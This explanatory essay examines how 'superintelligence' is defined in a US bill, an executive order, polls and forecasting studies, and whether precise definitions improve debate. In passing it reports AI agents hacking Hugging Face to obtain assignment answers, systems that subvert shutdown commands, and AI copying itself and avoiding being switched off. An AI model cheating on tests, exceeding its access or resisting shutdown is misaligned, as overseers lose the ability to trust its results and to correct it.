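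Sanders and Casar had partly answered this charge before the article appeared. Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. This fits the definition, since a program that finds tumours in X-rays meets neither condition and has none of the listed characteristics. But Reason's charge concerns the leading general models, and many of the medical discoveries Casar hopes for may come from those models.

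The wide definition can also be defended. If superintelligence would be beyond human control, a law that applied only once it existed would come too late. Legislators who accept this have to prohibit something earlier and weaker, and a list of warning signs is a reasonable way to do it. The press release mentions systems that subvert commands to shut down, which would be dangerous at any level of intelligence. The remaining objection is mainly to the bill's name, because voters who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise that it could cover the chatbot they use at work.

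Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI and shares the sponsors' fears, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The ban would avoid the word "superintelligence" and prohibit a process instead of a level of ability. But AI already does part of the work of building better AI, and METR thinks this is probably why Anthropic's research has sped up so much. Congress would have to decide whether the ban starts when AI writes some of the code, when it chooses the experiments, or when people no longer take part.

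The table applies the executive order, the first condition in the bill's summary and the 2025 statement to the same systems.

| System | Super Intelligence under the order? | Superintelligence under the bill's first condition? | Superintelligence under the 2025 statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Yes | No | No |
| Pluribus | Yes | No, but it has a precursor characteristic | No |
| Today's leading models | Yes | Probably, if "human" means an average adult | No |
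| System A | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Equal to the best expert in every field | Yes | Yes | No |
| Far better than everyone at everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three texts agree only about the last system, which nobody has built. When one politician says "we must lead the world in superintelligence" and another says "we must ban superintelligence", the first may mean the system in the first row and the second may mean the system in the last.

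### What are voters being asked?

Shortly before its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of about 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought "superhuman" AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This is good evidence that people are worried but weaker evidence that they support a particular ban, because one person may have imagined a robot army, another a chatbot that does their job, and a third a machine that outperforms all of humanity at science.

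Pollsters could test how much the definition matters by asking 1,000 people whether the government should ban "superintelligence" without explaining it, and giving another 1,000 the definition from the Sanders-Casar summary. With groups of that size, a difference of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. They could ask a third group about AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave forecasts 69 years apart for two similar descriptions of AI, and most voters have thought about these distinctions much less.

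Before signing his order, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". In this vote, the best known on the word, Stanciuc reports that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". The voters were Trump's followers rather than a random sample of Americans, and they weren't asked what the word meant. "Artificial intelligence" was not an option, so the result doesn't show whether they wanted a new name.

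The order has made future polls harder to interpret. The White House now runs a competition in which children explore "super intelligence", so a parent asked whether the government should ban superintelligence may think the question is about the technology in the competition.

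## Do precise definitions improve the debate?

A pollster who worries that parents are thinking of the White House competition when they answer can define superintelligence in the question. It is less clear that everyone else in the debate should be as careful.

The main argument for precision is that people can check a precise claim. They can find out later whether a forecast came true, and they can test an argument one step at a time. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tested Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion in this way. In his 2014 book, Bostrom had used a simple model:

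dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the intelligence of a system, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But recalcitrance may rise too, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose O = 2I and R = 1 + I. A system at level 1 gains 1 point a year, a system at level 9 gains 1.8, and a system at level 99 gains 1.98. Growth stays below 2 points a year at every level, so there is no intelligence explosion.

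Bostrom gave no units for these quantities, so nobody could measure them to find out which case was realistic. Benthall called his definition of superintelligence "provocative but fuzzy" and replaced its "virtually all domains" with prediction, a single ability that self-improvement requires. A system's calculations can't be better than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware allows, and it can't improve its starting assumptions without data. Benthall concluded that no system could cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting itself, because it would need better hardware and data from the outside world.

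Because Benthall's argument is precise, readers can easily see that he showed limits exist but did not estimate how far away they are. Forethought's rough estimate of that distance leaves room for enormous improvements in software.

### A danger can be real before anyone defines it

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry in the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, so there is clearly a real difference in intelligence to discuss. They also note that a forest fire will burn someone caught in it whether or not that person understands the chemistry. People made fire long before they understood combustion, and AI companies could similarly build superintelligence without being able to define it.

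This is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence can't be dangerous because the word is vague, but it is less useful for deciding what to do. People in a burning forest can see the fire, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, and much of the debate is about whether one is coming. Preventing fires also requires more exact concepts than escaping them. Safety rules, for example, classify liquid fuels by flash point, the lowest temperature at which their vapour can catch fire.

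AI treaties would need similar measurements. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay that calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies would scale "slowly and safely towards superintelligence". Inspectors could verify this only by measuring something, perhaps computing power or how much AI research is automated. The treaty could therefore be precise without defining superintelligence.

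### Intelligence has no sharp lines

Genewein and colleagues avoid an exact threshold for superintelligence because they see intelligence as a continuum. They want to study the routes from AGI to superintelligence, and they can do that without deciding exactly where superintelligence begins.

But people often draw exact lines on a continuum. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour lets drivers and police apply the same rule, even though driving at 51 isn't a different kind of activity. Genewein and colleagues don't need such a line because nothing in their report depends on whether a borderline system counts as superintelligence, but a bet, a contract or a law with a 20-year prison sentence does need one. Even they used numbers to describe the experts a superintelligence has to beat.

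### Is intelligence the wrong thing to define?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and propose discussing capability and power instead (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Roughly, capability is what a system can do, and power is how much it can change the world.

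Narayanan and Kapoor think humans are powerful because of their tools, not because of their brains alone, so better AI makes people more capable too. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". If the definition lets people use any existing AI, for example, no AI can outperform them by much, because they can use it themselves.

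Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions. They say that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, and that it will not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant people with modern training and tools, not the limits of the brain. Specifying this from the start would have prevented this part of the argument, so their own case shows that precision can help.

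Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Alexander and his colleagues about how AI will develop. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander's group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They reply that a system can't remove obstacles such as slow institutions by improving its own design. Separating capability from power makes this disagreement clearer, but predicting an AI's power still requires knowing what it can do, so it seems better to define both than to replace one with the other.

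The word "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" has also caused confusion. Some readers took it to mean unimportant. Others became more sympathetic to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, although the essay predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities improve rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they would ideally have called it "AI as Technology".

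In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) argues that narrow systems, which he calls "savants", can be just as dangerous as a superintelligence. A savant greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding program does. He thinks the danger comes more from the weapons, laboratories and networks connected to a mind than from the mind itself. Stalin, for example, was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in two years without a war. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it, but Sotos worries that malicious people with savant software will create one first.

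He calculates how much a superintelligence would add to the risk. If N people could each destroy civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, civilisation's median remaining lifetime is

ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P)) years

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a P of one in a million, the result is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P is equivalent to adding one more biologist, and shortens this by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, it shortens the result by less than 7 hours.

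The result depends almost entirely on P. Sotos also considers a much more murderous superintelligence, with a 5 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year, and counts it as 50,000 extra biologists. By his formula, it would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He argues that 50,000 people with this ability are more likely than software that wants to kill everyone, and will come sooner. No definition can settle whether he is right, but he had to define both savants and superintelligence before he could compare their risks.

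After the columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Yudkowsky about his book, Newport complained that Yudkowsky had explained why superintelligence would be bad but not how anyone would build it. Newport compared this to a conference talk on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs when nobody there can clone one. He thinks ChatGPT's release led people who had been asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived to start assuming that it would.

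The safety researcher replied under the article that a talk on fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a tyrannosaur and disagreed mainly about whether it would take 5 years or 15. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 50%. Another reader objected that experts had also been wrong about self-driving cars and fusion power.

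Newport is right that defining something is not evidence that it will exist. But his own evidence is out of date. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. In 2026, as Genewein and colleagues note, AI helped to translate a software project of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Newport also mocked the idea of an AI "slightly smarter than ourselves (whatever that means)". If supporters of that idea defined what they meant, he could tell them what evidence would change his mind.

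### Tests get gamed and moved

Once people agree on a test, companies have a reason to train their systems to pass it, and a system can pass without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. The system may also cheat, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their assignment. If it passes without cheating, critics may say the test was too easy and propose a harder one.

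In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, people from both camps predict that AI will match or beat human experts on most current tests. They think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system will do so on every standard test that the leading companies used in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that this would be little evidence that AI could replace people, since a system might fix isolated software bugs better than any programmer but still fail as an employee. The *AI 2027* camp agrees that a gap exists between test scores and usefulness, but thinks it is smaller.

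Some tests are harder to game. An unsolved mathematical problem has no known solution that a company could train a system on. Examiners can also keep questions secret or choose them after the company has finished the system. When people change a test, they can say what the old one failed to measure. If a system passes an exam for accountants but cannot keep a company's books, the exam left something out, and a new test is reasonable. It is less reasonable to reject the exam only because a machine has passed it.

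Expert judges are more flexible than a fixed test, but people may not trust them. In a forecasting project on AI risk, one participant complained that his answers were "so extremely sensitive to what counts/who's judging" that his forecast was essentially meaningless.

### Do shared definitions bring people together?

That complaint comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people with opposing views answer the same questions and work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other experts.

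The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or at least a million years in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants debated online and summarised each other's views in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together with the organisers, the participants suggested about 250 "cruxes", events by 2030 that might change their minds, and made forecasts for the most promising ones.

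| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| "Powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but they hardly changed their estimates. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points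 to 21.5.

The shared definitions did show where the two groups disagreed. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains, and it counted as achieved once more than 60 per cent of a panel of economists agreed that it had been. Both groups thought this very likely to happen this century, but they disagreed about what would follow. Their median dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, and robots to lag behind. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4 per cent in the other group. Much of this resembles what Narayanan and Kapoor say about power.

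People can also agree on an exact definition of an event but disagree about what it would mean. Ten of the 22 participants thought that economic growth above 15 per cent would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come.

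The project had no comparison group that debated without shared definitions, so it can't show how much the definitions helped. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the effect of better definitions as an open question. The twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and they are not typical of the public, who may be more confused about the word "superintelligence".

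Exact questions do let people check forecasts against results. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to the AI test results that later occurred.

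Opponents made more progress in 2025, when they discussed the next few years. At a two-day workshop in July, participants including Kapoor and an *AI 2027* writer looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In a later joint article, the two camps defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all. They still disagreed about whether a company could develop strong AGI in a laboratory or would need years of feedback from the real world.

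But a forecast can be wrong even when both camps agree on it. Both expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029, but it did so in mathematics in 2026. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought a similar milestone might well arrive before 2028.

Two other studies suggest that clearer definitions can remove only part of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast and finds that people differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, rather than in their moral values. It also finds that they have different ideas of intelligence and control, which better definitions could address. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part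 in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers.

People sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the forecast. The two camps jointly called for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, RAND, 2026) similarly looks for conditions that would make any future with advanced AI go better, such as stability among rival powers.

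### Rewriting a public claim

According to the joint article, major AI companies claim that they will "achieve superintelligence by 2027 or 2028". An invented company that adopted something close to Genewein and colleagues' standard could write this instead:

> By the end of 2028, we will have an AI system that can achieve more in one year than about 30,000 experts achieved in the same field between 2010 and 2020. It will do this in at least 95 of 100 fields, which examiners will draw at random from a public list of 1,000 once the system is finished. It will use at most 1 GW of power, and people will help only with physical work. In each field, seven independent specialists will compare the results, and at least five must find the system's clearly better. We think there is a 60 per cent chance it will pass.

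The test uses a field's actual record in place of the imagined group of experts, since nobody could hire 30,000 people for ten years to run it. The random draw makes it harder to train the system for the test. A critic could still dispute every part of the claim.

| Part | Rewritten claim | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison class | 30,000 experts with the tools of 2010 to 2020 | They were not well coordinated, and experts in 2028 will have better tools |
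| Breadth | 95 of 100 fields | The system could fail at five of the most important fields |
| Margin | "Clearly better" | A small lead might be enough |
| Speed | One year instead of ten | In fields that depend on long drug trials, no system could pass |
| Resources | 1 GW, with human help for physical work | A system that needs 6 GW would fail, though a company could still run it |
| Test | Five of seven specialists | They may know which work is the AI's, and judge it too kindly or too harshly |

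These are objections to the wording, and the company could answer some of them by changing a number. A critic who accepts the wording can still argue that no system will pass. Tadepalli might say that collecting data will take too long in most fields. Narayanan and Kapoor might say that a system can't acquire some kinds of knowledge without years of use in the real world.

The critic can also give a probability, say a 10 per cent chance that the system will pass. Forecasters often score such predictions by the square of the error, so a lower score is better. If the system passes, the company scores 0.4² = 0.16 and the critic 0.9² = 0.81. If it fails, the company scores 0.36 and the critic 0.01. They would have to wait until the end of 2029 for the result, because the test takes a year.

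The rewritten claim would be a poor trigger for safety rules. A system that passed only in biology and chemistry would fail the test by a wide margin, but it might be the kind of savant that Sotos fears.
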